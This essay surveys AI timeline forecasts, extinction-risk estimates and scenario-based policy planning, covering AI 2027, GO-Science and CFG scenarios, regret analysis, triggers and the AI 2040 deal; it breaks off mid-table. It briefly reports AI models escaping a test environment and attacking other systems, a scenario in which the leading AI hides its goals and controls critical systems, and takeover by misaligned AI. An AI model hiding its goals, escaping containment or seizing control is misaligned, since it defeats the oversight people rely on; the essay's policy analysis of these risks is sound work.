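A writer who works on AI governance accepted most of the technical criticism but disputed this advice. The writer looked for examples of such life decisions and found people moving into AI safety, saving more, giving money away instead of saving it, and putting off having children, doing a doctorate or buying a house. The writer considered these reasonable hedges for anyone who thinks AGI has a decent chance of arriving in their lifetime. Staying in one's job is also a bet that little will change.

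The writer also doubted that robust plans exist in AI governance. Someone who expects AGI in a few years might go into state politics or seek influence with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years would do better to build up expertise. A person who tries to do some of each may do both badly.

Whether that is right depends on how good the compromise is. The funder's adaptable project, worth 9 in every case, is an excellent choice if she is very unsure of the date. If it were worth only 6, she would always do better with the quick project or the slow one, and even a poor forecast could help her choose. A field can hedge more easily than one person because some members can work in state politics while others study.

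The reply is less convincing about the downsides. Waiting three years to have children may make little difference to a 25-year-old, but a 38-year-old can lose the chance to have them. On the whole, titotal's warning is right for choices that people can't undo, but the reply is right about a career move that someone could reverse after a year.

### How the predictions have turned out

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with the 85% forecast in *AI 2027*. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

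The 65% figure is rough, and the forecasters graded themselves. They averaged their predictions by category. Averaging over individual predictions, many of which concern computing power, would have given 75% or 84%, depending on the kind of average. By August 2026, with more data and some changes of method, AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%.

Some of the wrong predictions in *AI 2027* matter more to decisions than the overall pace does. The 
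scenario has OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it at the end of 2025, but the leading American companies were within about two months of one another. The Oversight Committee's vote would therefore matter less than it does in the story. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would merge its AI projects and give computing power a high priority by mid-2026, and the team has seen no sign of this. An official who had planned for one American company well ahead of its rivals and a mobilised China would have prepared for the wrong situation.

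The team's dates have moved in both directions. At publication, Scott Alexander suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. The later forecasts use several milestones, including an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A company with a superhuman AI researcher would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

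| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo's median is 2028 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median is 2029; Lifland's is the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028, moved from late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | The whole team thinks it likely in 2027 |
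| November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The April change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The much larger change in November followed a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to imply that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

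The models have been wrong in both directions. In August, Lifland thought the original model had been too fast, and was glad he had made his own forecast later than its output. By November, the new model looked too slow. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but a reader who relied on the latest figure could have changed plans twice in a year. The newer forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so an official can't use them to predict what will happen if governments act.

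Others read the November evidence differently. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in *AI 2027* with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The scenario's figures were 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. Naam and METR could both be right, because many AIs working on short tasks could speed up research substantially even if none could complete a long task alone. AI progress can therefore be ahead of *AI 2027* on one measure and far behind it on another. Naam's measure is more relevant to a company planning to hand month-long projects to AI.

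Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step from AI research to everything else. METR measured how much AI is speeding up AI research, but people who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually argue that other things will hold AI back, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields. METR's report has no evidence on that. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the report a strong reason to expect automated AI research sooner, and a moderate reason to think that progress would then keep accelerating until superintelligence. Every path in *AI 2027* includes this doubtful step from automated AI research to superintelligence, and the good predictions about revenue are very little evidence for it. Sarma and colleagues warn more generally that forecasters who do well on short, precise questions may do badly on long,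 vague ones.

### Whether governments should use probabilities of extinction

Forecasts of human extinction are harder to check than forecasts of dates, because no one would be left to see whether they came true. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't use such forecasts. They know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think none works for extinction.

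A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. She can calculate the risk from a theory, as astronomers do when they use the frequency of small asteroids to work out the risk from large ones, but nobody has such a theory of AI. Or she can offer her own judgement and point to her record on past forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe judgements of this last kind as guesses, and note that they vary widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Forecasting experts' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave estimates of about 1% or less. The participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

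A good record doesn't show who is right, because overestimating the probability of rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and another who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first has the better logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than anyone will ever answer.

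Their other objection is about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people do has to explain why, and a forecaster's feeling that the probability is 10% isn't an explanation. If it stops companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, the people who would have used those models deserve a better reason. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies and other private decision makers using such forecasts, so their argument doesn't rule out a researcher choosing a career based on one.

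A product manager at Metaculus replied that even for unique events, probabilities make disagreements clear and let people see over time whose predictions hold up. People can check forecasts of AI's progress this way, but not forecasts of extinction. Aryeh Englander, who researches AI risk, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restrictive policies are unnecessary and likely to increase it.

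A government also may not need a precise estimate of the risk. If a policy is worth having whenever the risk is above 0.2%, the median AI expert and the median forecasting expert would both support it, though their estimates differ by a factor of eight. If it is worth having only when the risk is above 1%, the median AI expert would support it, but about three-quarters of the forecasting experts wouldn't. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest in the second case, because the decision depends on whose guess the government trusts. They advised choosing policies that do some good across the whole range of estimates. They developed this advice in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), which predicts that AI will transform society over decades and recommends making society more resilient to whatever goes wrong.

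### What changes if the date moves by three years

Suppose one forecaster thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2027 to 2032, and another thinks the same about 2030 to 2035. At the end of 2026, three people are each considering a project that will help only if it is finished before the year transformative AI arrives.

| Length of project | Chance of finishing in time, 2027–2032 forecast | Chance of finishing in time, 2030–2035 forecast |
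|---|---|---|
| One year | 83% | 100% |
| Four years | 33% | 83% |
| Ten years | 0% | 0% |

If each of them wants at least an even chance of finishing in time, the one-year project is worth starting under either forecast and the ten-year project under neither, so only the person with the four-year project needs to know which forecaster is right. A student considering a doctorate is often in the same position. So is a donor saving money for the 2028 American presidential election, which would come too late to affect AI that arrives in 2027 but early enough to affect AI that arrives in 2030.

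Campaigners for a pause might also plan differently depending on when they expect a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and colleagues say that if one is coming in 2027, it is incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow the most advanced AI development, because companies aren't on track to align such a system. If it is coming in 2030, campaigners might reasonably spend a year preparing an international agreement first.

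Other decisions can follow events instead of a forecast date. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments adjust jobs policies when they see workers being displaced, fund innovation continuously whatever they believe about timelines, and base security measures on what AI can already do and whether it changes existing risks. They also propose triggers for dropping the assumption that AGI is far away, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. An agency that watches for these signs has less need to choose between forecasts of 2027 and 2030 in advance, provided it can act quickly once the signs appear.

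The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says a plan is bad if it assumes there will be more time than that, or if it works only when everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. Someone who spends all her savings because she expects the world to change completely next year has no fallback if it doesn't. A student whose doctorate will be of no use to anyone until 2030 is assuming there will be more time, but might avoid both problems by choosing a topic that produces something useful in its first year.

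## Testing policies against several scenarios

An official who can't tell whether a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 or 2035 can ask how each policy would turn out in several futures, instead of planning for one date. She can then look for a policy that does acceptably well in all of them, which planners call a robust option. GO-Science in Britain and the European think tank CFG have both published scenarios for this purpose. What she learns from them depends on which futures they cover and how she accounts for some being more likely than others.

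### How GO-Science arrived at five futures

GO-Science built its first set quickly, in time for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the work had four steps:

1. Staff and outside experts listed 27 things that were both important to the future of AI and highly uncertain. They grouped these into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI would be, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate.
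2. For each uncertainty they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Capability, for example, ran from gradual improvement in systems that respond when asked to an early AGI that sets its own goals.
3. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties make 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Staff compared every outcome with every other and threw out the combinations that made little sense, which left 13. Experts then voted, and GO-Science kept five that it judged diverse and interesting enough.
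4. Staff turned each of the five into a full story.

The experts weren't voting on which futures were likely, so the five scenarios are not a representative sample. A policy that works in four of them doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of working. GO-Science also deliberately left out any future that was largely benign. It scored global cooperation from 1 to 5, and no scenario scored above 3. A policy that needs close cooperation between countries would therefore have looked bad in every test, even if such cooperation was possible.

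For the June 2026 edition, GO-Science kept the method but rewrote all the scenarios. It made job losses a sixth uncertainty, because reviewers had pointed out that how much people use AI is different from how many jobs it replaces. It also added a more hopeful scenario, "Augmented Growth", to balance the set.

| Scenario | AI progress | Jobs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows after 2028 | Losses mainly in junior and routine roles | Defences generally keep up with attacks |
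| Open Frontier | Slows after 2028 | Considerable losses | Attacks generally outpace defences |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Some losses, many new jobs | Shared standards keep most systems safe |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Many office workers lose their jobs by 2030 | Systems are generally safe |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029 | Unemployment above recession levels | The leading system hides its goals and controls critical systems |

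The five scenarios cover a narrower range than they seem to. Even in "Slow Burn", AI in 2030 is much more capable than it was in 2026. AI doesn't take off before 2029 in any of the scenarios, although the *AI 2027* team now thinks that AI could well be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. An official who has tested her plan against all five still doesn't know how it would cope with that. GO-Science suggests that officials separately test their plans against sudden shocks, and she could include an earlier take-off among them.

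### What an official has to add

GO-Science had a good reason to leave UK policy out of its scenarios. If a scenario already included a retraining scheme, someone using it to test another scheme couldn't tell which one had kept unemployment down. GO-Science admits it is implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

Testing a policy against several scenarios can help an official improve it without knowing which future is coming. Suppose she wants to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI, and her first idea is to teach them to audit AI systems. This could work in "Slow Burn", where auditing AI is one of the few new kinds of job. But in "Take-Off", most new jobs need manual skill, physical presence or human contact, and only half of the people AI replaces find other work. Her scheme would train people for jobs that AI does better. Training them for care work looks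 safer. In "Transformation Economy", GO-Science expects many displaced workers to end up in care, hospitality and construction, though on much lower pay.

But the scenarios only gave her a description of the job market. She supplied both schemes, guessed at their effects and still has to find out what they cost. She also tested them as if no other department had done anything. GO-Science warns that tax revenues could fall after 2030 in "Transformation Economy", so the Treasury might run out of money for retraining just when most people needed it. That would depend on tax policy, which isn't in the scenario. If ten departments run their tests separately, all ten could approve plans that rely on the same money.

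She also has to decide how much attention each future deserves. GO-Science didn't estimate likelihoods because, it argues, this kind of uncertainty can't be resolved by gathering more data or calculating probabilities. Leaving them out also lets departments start work without first settling a question on which experts differ by decades, and it prevents ministers from dismissing an unwelcome scenario by pointing to its low probability. But officials make judgements about likelihood anyway. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed that advanced AI would exist and dropped the two in which progress slows. That may well have been right, but without a stated probability it is hard for anyone else to question the decision.

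### Twenty policies for five European futures

CFG built its scenarios in a similar way, but with more variables. It started with 25 and kept nine that mattered to decisions and didn't depend too much on one another. It dropped job losses, for example, because they mostly follow from how much AI can do by itself. It then turned each variable into a yes-or-no question with a definite threshold. One question is whether AI agents could make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have agreed to binding limits on the most powerful AI.

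Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. CFG's researchers looked at the answers in pairs and threes, discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten types. The published set has five main scenarios. In "Plateau", progress runs into diminishing returns. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate. In "Arms Race", the United States and China compete for strategic advantage. In "Diplomacy", a serious incident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to negotiate. In "Takeoff", AI automates its own development.

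CFG also left out futures that it considered plausible, in which people can freely download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought that misuse mattered more for policy, and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. This is a reasonable way to choose what to warn people about, but the resulting scenarios are a poor test of a ban on releasing such models, because they include no future in which the models do a lot of good and little harm.

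In *AI Preparedness*, CFG then used the scenarios to choose policies. Evaluators rated more than forty ideas for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and how well each would hold up across the five futures. They also said how confident they were in recommending each one and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty, including hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, funding safety research, and building a jointly governed European AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre. CFG marked an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators thought it could do serious harm in a particular scenario.

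This gives an official much more than GO-Science does, because it includes policy options that have already been tested. But the tests were expert ratings, and some are generous. One of the six most urgent options is a single European market for capital, which would make it easier for AI companies to raise money. CFG rates this as critical in "Big AI" and "Arms Race", essential in "Takeoff", important in "Diplomacy" and valuable, if less urgent, in "Plateau". It also gives the option the lowest score for political feasibility and the highest for difficulty, since 27 countries would have to harmonise their insolvency laws and financial rules. CFG warns that in "Takeoff" Europe could use only the capacity it had already built. If takeoff came in 2028, an unfinished capital market might not help at all.

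CFG also tells governments not to adopt only some of the twenty options. The CERN-style laboratory, for instance, needs computing power that another option would provide, and CFG fears that a partial selection would leave Europe with scattered capabilities that can't compete. This is hard to reconcile with calling each option robust. If a policy works in all five futures only when politicians also pass several others, its success depends on political decisions at least as uncertain as the pace of AI. A finance minister who could fund only four options would want to know which four still work without the rest.

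### Measuring regret

Ratings like CFG's show how much an option would help in each future, but the minister also needs to know what she gives up by choosing it. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (2006), by Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes robust decision-making, a method for comparing plans that takes these trade-offs into account. An analyst starts with a plan instead of a set of scenarios. She tests it against a very large number of possible futures, usually on a computer, and looks for the conditions that make it fail. Those conditions become her scenarios, and she works out the trade-offs involved in guarding against them. Every scenario therefore matters to the decision, whereas a user of the GO-Science set has to find out which of the five matter to hers.

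An early RAND study compared climate policies in 1,611 simulated futures. A carbon tax by itself did best if climate change caused little damage and new technology spread easily. Otherwise, a tax combined with subsidies for clean technology did better. The combination was only slightly worse where the tax alone did best, so it was the robust choice. People who disagreed about the climate could see how much they would have to disagree before it affected which policy to choose.

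Nobody has a simulation of AI's effects that could be trusted with this job, so a government would have to use its own judgement for the numbers. Suppose it can afford one of three policies. It can bet on takeoff, by imposing emergency controls now and putting its best people on them. It can wait. Or it can build the capacity to respond, by hiring experts, learning to test AI systems and drafting laws it might need. The regret of a policy in a given future is how much worse it does there than the best available policy:

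regret(a, s) = (best result available in s) − U(a, s)

In this table, the first number in each cell is an invented value for the result, and the number in brackets is the regret.

| Policy | Takeoff | Continued progress | Slow progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on takeoff | 10 (0) | 3 (2) | 0 (8) | 8 |
| Wait | 0 (10) | 4 (1) | 8 (0) | 10 |
| Build response capacity | 7 (3) | 5 (0) | 5 (3) | 3 |

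A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should build capacity. It would then do at most 3 worse than it could have done, while the other two policies risk a regret of 8 or 10. The rule is attractive because it doesn't require any probabilities.

But suppose the government has good evidence that the chance of takeoff is 90%, with 5% for each of the other futures. Betting on takeoff then has an expected value of

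0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.15

and building capacity has an expected value of

0.9 × 7 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 5 = 6.8

The bet is clearly better. A government that still chose capacity would give up 2.35 to protect itself from a future it thought had a 5% chance.

Another weakness of the regret rule is that its answer can change when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Say an adviser proposes a crash programme worth 16 in a takeoff, 0 if progress continues and −2 if it slows. The best result in a takeoff is now 16, so the largest regret for building capacity rises from 3 to 9. The largest regret is 10 for the crash programme and still 8 for the bet on takeoff. Under the rule, the government should now bet on takeoff, although it has learned nothing about AI and won't adopt the adviser's idea.

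### How much probability an official needs

The 90% case shows that leaving out probabilities can lead to large losses, but rough probabilities can be enough to choose a policy. If the two slower futures are equally likely, waiting is the best of the three policies when the chance of takeoff is below 12.5%, betting is best when it is above about 54%, and building capacity is best in between. Two advisers who put the chance at 15% and 50% don't need to resolve their disagreement to make this decision, because both estimates favor building capacity. The disagreement would matter if their estimates were 40% and 70%, because the higher one favors betting.

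An official can work out what she would have to believe for each option to be best, then ask whether she believes it. This seems a better way to use a set of scenarios than ignoring likelihood or trying to agree on a figure. It also helps her avoid treating every scenario as equally likely, which is an easy mistake when a set has no probabilities. Of GO-Science's five scenarios, two have slow progress, two have continued progress and one has a takeoff. An official who gives each the same weight is acting as if takeoff had a 20% chance, because of how GO-Science happened to divide up the possibilities.

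GO-Science still has a good case for leaving probabilities out of the report. Any it published in June 2026 would have been out of date after METR's November report on how fast Anthropic was progressing, and departments might have kept using them. Officials could instead get newer estimates from forecasters and apply them to the same five scenarios. Someone would then need to be responsible for checking whether a new estimate crosses one of the thresholds for their decision.

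### Policies that opponents agree on

People with opposed forecasts can sometimes agree on a policy without changing their minds. *Engaging Multiple Worldviews with Quantitative Decision Support* (2020) tries to find such policies with a version of robust decision-making. The researchers solved a simplified lake-management problem separately for three worldviews. They then assessed each worldview's solutions from the perspective of the other two, and used the disagreements to search for plans that people with any of the three could accept on their own terms.

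The same method applies to the three AI policies. Someone who is sure of takeoff would bet on it, and thinks waiting is worth 0. Someone who is sure of slow progress would wait, and thinks the bet is worth 0. But building capacity is worth 7 out of a possible 10 to the first person and 5 out of a possible 8 to the second, so both might settle for it.

Something like this happened in November 2025, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027*, published a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft of the essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, the two groups still disagree greatly about the future. At the time, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen's median dates for AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans ranged from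 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

They nevertheless agreed on these points:

- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not rely on alignment as the only defence.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
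- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to be open about their safety measures, with independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers.
- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow what is happening.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The agreement is more convincing because these people disagree about so much else. It has also outlasted some of the forecasts in the same essay. All five thought AI this strong would probably not arrive before 2029, but a year later the *AI 2027* team gave much earlier dates. None of the policies depended on the date, so an official who had started hiring experts because of the essay would have had no reason to stop.

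But the list omits the policy on which the two sides differ most, the pause or slowdown that Lifland and colleagues want if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027. They also agree only partly on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think other ways of controlling AI will help to manage its effects, while *AI 2027* expects those to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If *AI 2027* is right, a government that did only what is on the list could still lose control. In the table, it would get the 7 instead of the 10, and the real gap might be far larger.

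In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, tried to address the hardest disagreement, which concerned automated AI research. The month before, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools to "pace" it. IFP found reasonable evidence that companies were moving towards full automation, but much less evidence about how far this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It therefore looked for measures that would cost little or be clearly useful even if the danger never materialised. The measures also had to address only serious and irreversible harms, and they could not slow the spread of existing AI, put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that was likely to be misused.

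IFP made 23 recommendations. It wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI, at least $84 million a year and direct access to senior officials. It also proposes defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, technology for checking that other countries keep to an AI agreement, and tighter controls on chip exports. Many of these would be worth having even if AI advances slowly, since hospitals need protection from hackers and epidemics regardless.

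The export controls are harder to call robust. IFP argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks. But someone who thinks the race itself is the main danger might expect tighter controls to make China less willing to cooperate. IFP also chose its measures alone, whereas people from both camps signed the joint essay, so IFP's list is weaker evidence that opponents would agree on the measures.

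IFP's best proposal for reaching agreement is for the government and companies to decide in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research or useful products. A sceptic who is sure that nobody will ever reach a threshold could agree to this because it means giving up very little, and someone who expects companies to reach one next year could agree because it provides a plan. They will probably argue about where to put the thresholds, but that is a narrower argument than whether to slow down AI.

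### Whether AI has already set off the triggers

A threshold like this is a trigger, which is an observable event, named in advance, that calls for starting or revising a plan. RAND proposed two triggers, one for when AI could complete several-week software projects on its own and another for when it had automated more than half of AI research. By the end of 2026, it was hard to say whether AI had reached either.

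For the software projects, the best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes about half the time. GO-Science reports that the horizon of leading models rose from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. At that rate, it would have reached 80 hours, about the working time in a two-week project, in about October 2026. GO-Science also cites a longer-run estimate of one doubling every seven months, which would put the date at about September 2027. Both dates are for a model that fails about half the time, and RAND may have had a more reliable one in mind.

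The second trigger is even harder to check, because nobody has settled what half of AI research means. Suppose a company's researchers spent 60% of their time writing code and running experiments and 40% deciding what to try. If AI now does 90% of the coding and experiments and 10% of the deciding, it has automated 58% of the total, which meets the trigger. A manager who cares mainly about who chooses the experiments would put the figure at 10%, which doesn't.

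The speed of progress gives another estimate of the share. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so automating half the work would double the speed. By this formula, Lifland and colleagues' figure for Anthropic, 1.7 times as fast, would mean that AI had automated about 41% of the work, which is close to the trigger but below it. The true share could easily be higher, because a shortage of computing power can limit how much automation speeds up research.

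An official should probably act as if at least one of RAND's triggers has been met or soon will be. She doesn't need to be certain, because the planned response is only to revise her assumptions, which carries little risk. If the response were to shut down a data centre, she would want much better evidence.

She can't get most of that evidence from outside the AI companies. IFP would like companies to publish how much research they delegate to AI, how often people check it, and how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments. Almost none of this is compulsory. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked other companies' systems, and IFP points out that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. A government that wants to rely on triggers therefore needs disclosure rules first.

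A government that sets triggers also has to act when one is met. Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers in the RAND report's summary but are more cautious later on. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to last for years, and that no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. So they advise against letting the indicators set off a response automatically. This is sensible, but it makes triggers much less useful to a busy government, because officials who have promised only to keep assessing the situation can keep putting off a decision. One compromise would be to commit to making a decision by a deadline without settling in advance what it will be. A minister could promise that, within 30 days of a trigger,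 she will either change the policy or publish her reasons for keeping it.

### When the signal comes too late

Even a clear trigger is useless if the danger arrives before the response takes effect. Suppose a government thinks AI will be dangerous once it can complete projects that take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours, and that passing and enforcing a law takes 18 months. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, it will grow about sixfold in that time, so the government should start work on the law when the horizon reaches about 340 hours. If the horizon doubles every three months, it will grow 64-fold, and the government should start at about 31 hours. At that pace, AI would have gone from 12 hours in February 2026 to 31 hours by June.

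So the trigger has to depend on how slow the government is as well as on what it fears. If the trigger is set early, progress might stall at 100 hours and leave the country with a law it didn't need. To avoid this, a government could draft the law at 31 hours, introduce it at 100 and bring it into force only when testing shows a real danger. By then most of the 18 months' work would be done. If progress stalled instead, the government would have lost only some of its lawyers' time.

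The policies that Sarma and colleagues would tie to events also need early preparation. They think security measures should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do far more harm than building testing capacity too soon. Governments can wait for job losses before helping displaced workers only if they have already set up the systems to deliver that help. Improving unemployment insurance and adding places on training schemes take years of legislation and administration, so a labour ministry that started only after mass layoffs would leave people without help during the worst of them.

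The same problem affects the government that chose to build response capacity because it had the smallest regret. The value of 7 for capacity in a takeoff assumes that the experts are in their jobs and the laws are ready when the takeoff begins. In a fourth possible future, takeoff comes in 2027, when the work is half done, so capacity is worth only 1 while the bet is still worth 10. Including this future raises the largest regret for building capacity to 9, while the largest regret for the bet stays at 8. A government that takes this future seriously and follows the regret rule has to bet on takeoff or find a way to build capacity faster.

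## Scenarios that recommend a course of action

In October 2025, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed testing AI policies by writing scenarios about them. Unlike an official who uses the GO-Science scenarios, the planner writes the scenario herself. It must describe a plausible future in which her policy makes the world better. At each step she asks what happens next, and whether anyone in the story would do better by acting differently. If she can't finish the story, the policy probably has a serious flaw. For example, a government that wrote out its preparations for a takeoff month by month might discover that its experts and laws would arrive too late.

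### How plans break

Writing a scenario can reveal that a proposal has almost no content. For example, a person who tries to write a story about the democratic, multinational development of AGI may realise that they don't know which countries would build what. Other proposals rely on a bad analogy. Retraining is a familiar response when machines take people's jobs, so a government might plan to move office workers into manual work. Anyone who writes this out as a scenario has to decide how long AI would need to master robotics and take the manual jobs too.

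A plan can also stop too early. Many people want America to beat China to AGI, but the writer Gwern asks what America would do with its lead in the year before China catches up. It could sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China access or enjoy the economic growth. Someone who can't choose among these hasn't explained why winning matters.

Optimistic scenarios often assume that people will ignore their own interests. If two countries sign a treaty to stop racing, for example, the writer has to explain why neither cheats, since each had been racing to win. One reader objected that this makes governments too rational, and cited Donald Trump's tariffs as a counterexample. AI Futures Project allows irrational behaviour if the writer gives a reason for it.

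A policy can work as intended and still leave the main problem unsolved. Suppose Congress had made AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause, and then the events of *AI 2027* took place. The law might have prevented some risky products, but OpenBrain would still have to choose between using an AI it doesn't trust and losing its lead to DeepCent. A supporter could reply that liability was only meant to help a little. Then she should write a story in which the law changes the outcome, and ask how much she had to distort events to get that result.

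The most useful example comes from the group's own drafting. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder. They realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their priorities for real policy as well. An arms-control specialist could perhaps have told them this quickly, but writing the scenario helped them identify a decision about funding the technology that has to be made years before the treaty.

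### What the test costs

AI Futures Project acknowledges four drawbacks of presenting a plan as a scenario. Readers can't tell which details the writer is sure of, or which ones the plan depends on, so they may argue about trivia. A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, which matters to a busy official. The writer may become more confident while still confused about the parts she skipped. She may also prepare too much for the one future she has described, which the group considers perhaps the biggest risk. The group recommends footnotes, a short summary, outside reviewers and more than one scenario.

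A policy can pass the test and still be bad, but decision-makers can reasonably refuse to consider one that fails it.

The planner also has to believe the result. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, about the war games that Japan's navy held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one, the officer playing the Americans hid his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle in much the same way.

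### The deal in *AI 2040*

AI Futures Project tested its own recommendations in *AI 2040*, which runs to 90 pages without supplements. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises it for business executives. In the scenario, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the President proposes a deal to end the race, and China accepts. Both countries declare their large stocks of AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and stop training new models, though existing models keep serving customers. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Most of the world has joined the agreement by then, and its members call themselves the Consortium.

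Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow progress whenever they need more time to be confident that it is safe. Companies publish almost all of their research, while customers' conversations stay private. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Governments try to keep progress reversible by relying more on bigger data centres than on better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but can't take back an algorithm.

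In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium pauses development at that level to work on alignment with the AIs' help. Regulators begin to relax the limits in 2040, and a cautious advance to superintelligence follows.

The delay creates a danger of its own, because the world keeps building chips. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and 100 times as much makes it about ten times as fast. A race from automated research to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 might take about five weeks if the deal collapsed after computing power had grown a hundredfold. The plan therefore gives the new data centres self-destruct switches that either government could use. As a cruder safeguard, China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia, so that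 each country could expect to lose them if the deal broke down.

*AI 2040* calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It would return the world to roughly the hardware it had before the deal, but everyone would still have any algorithms companies had published since. The principles of transparency and reversibility therefore conflict.

### The alternatives to Plan A

*AI 2040* recommends a course called Plan A. It also describes four other plans the United States could follow in 2029, one of which Lifland splits in two in a supplement. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of what would happen if the country attempted each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of the probability that each plan will happen.

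| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
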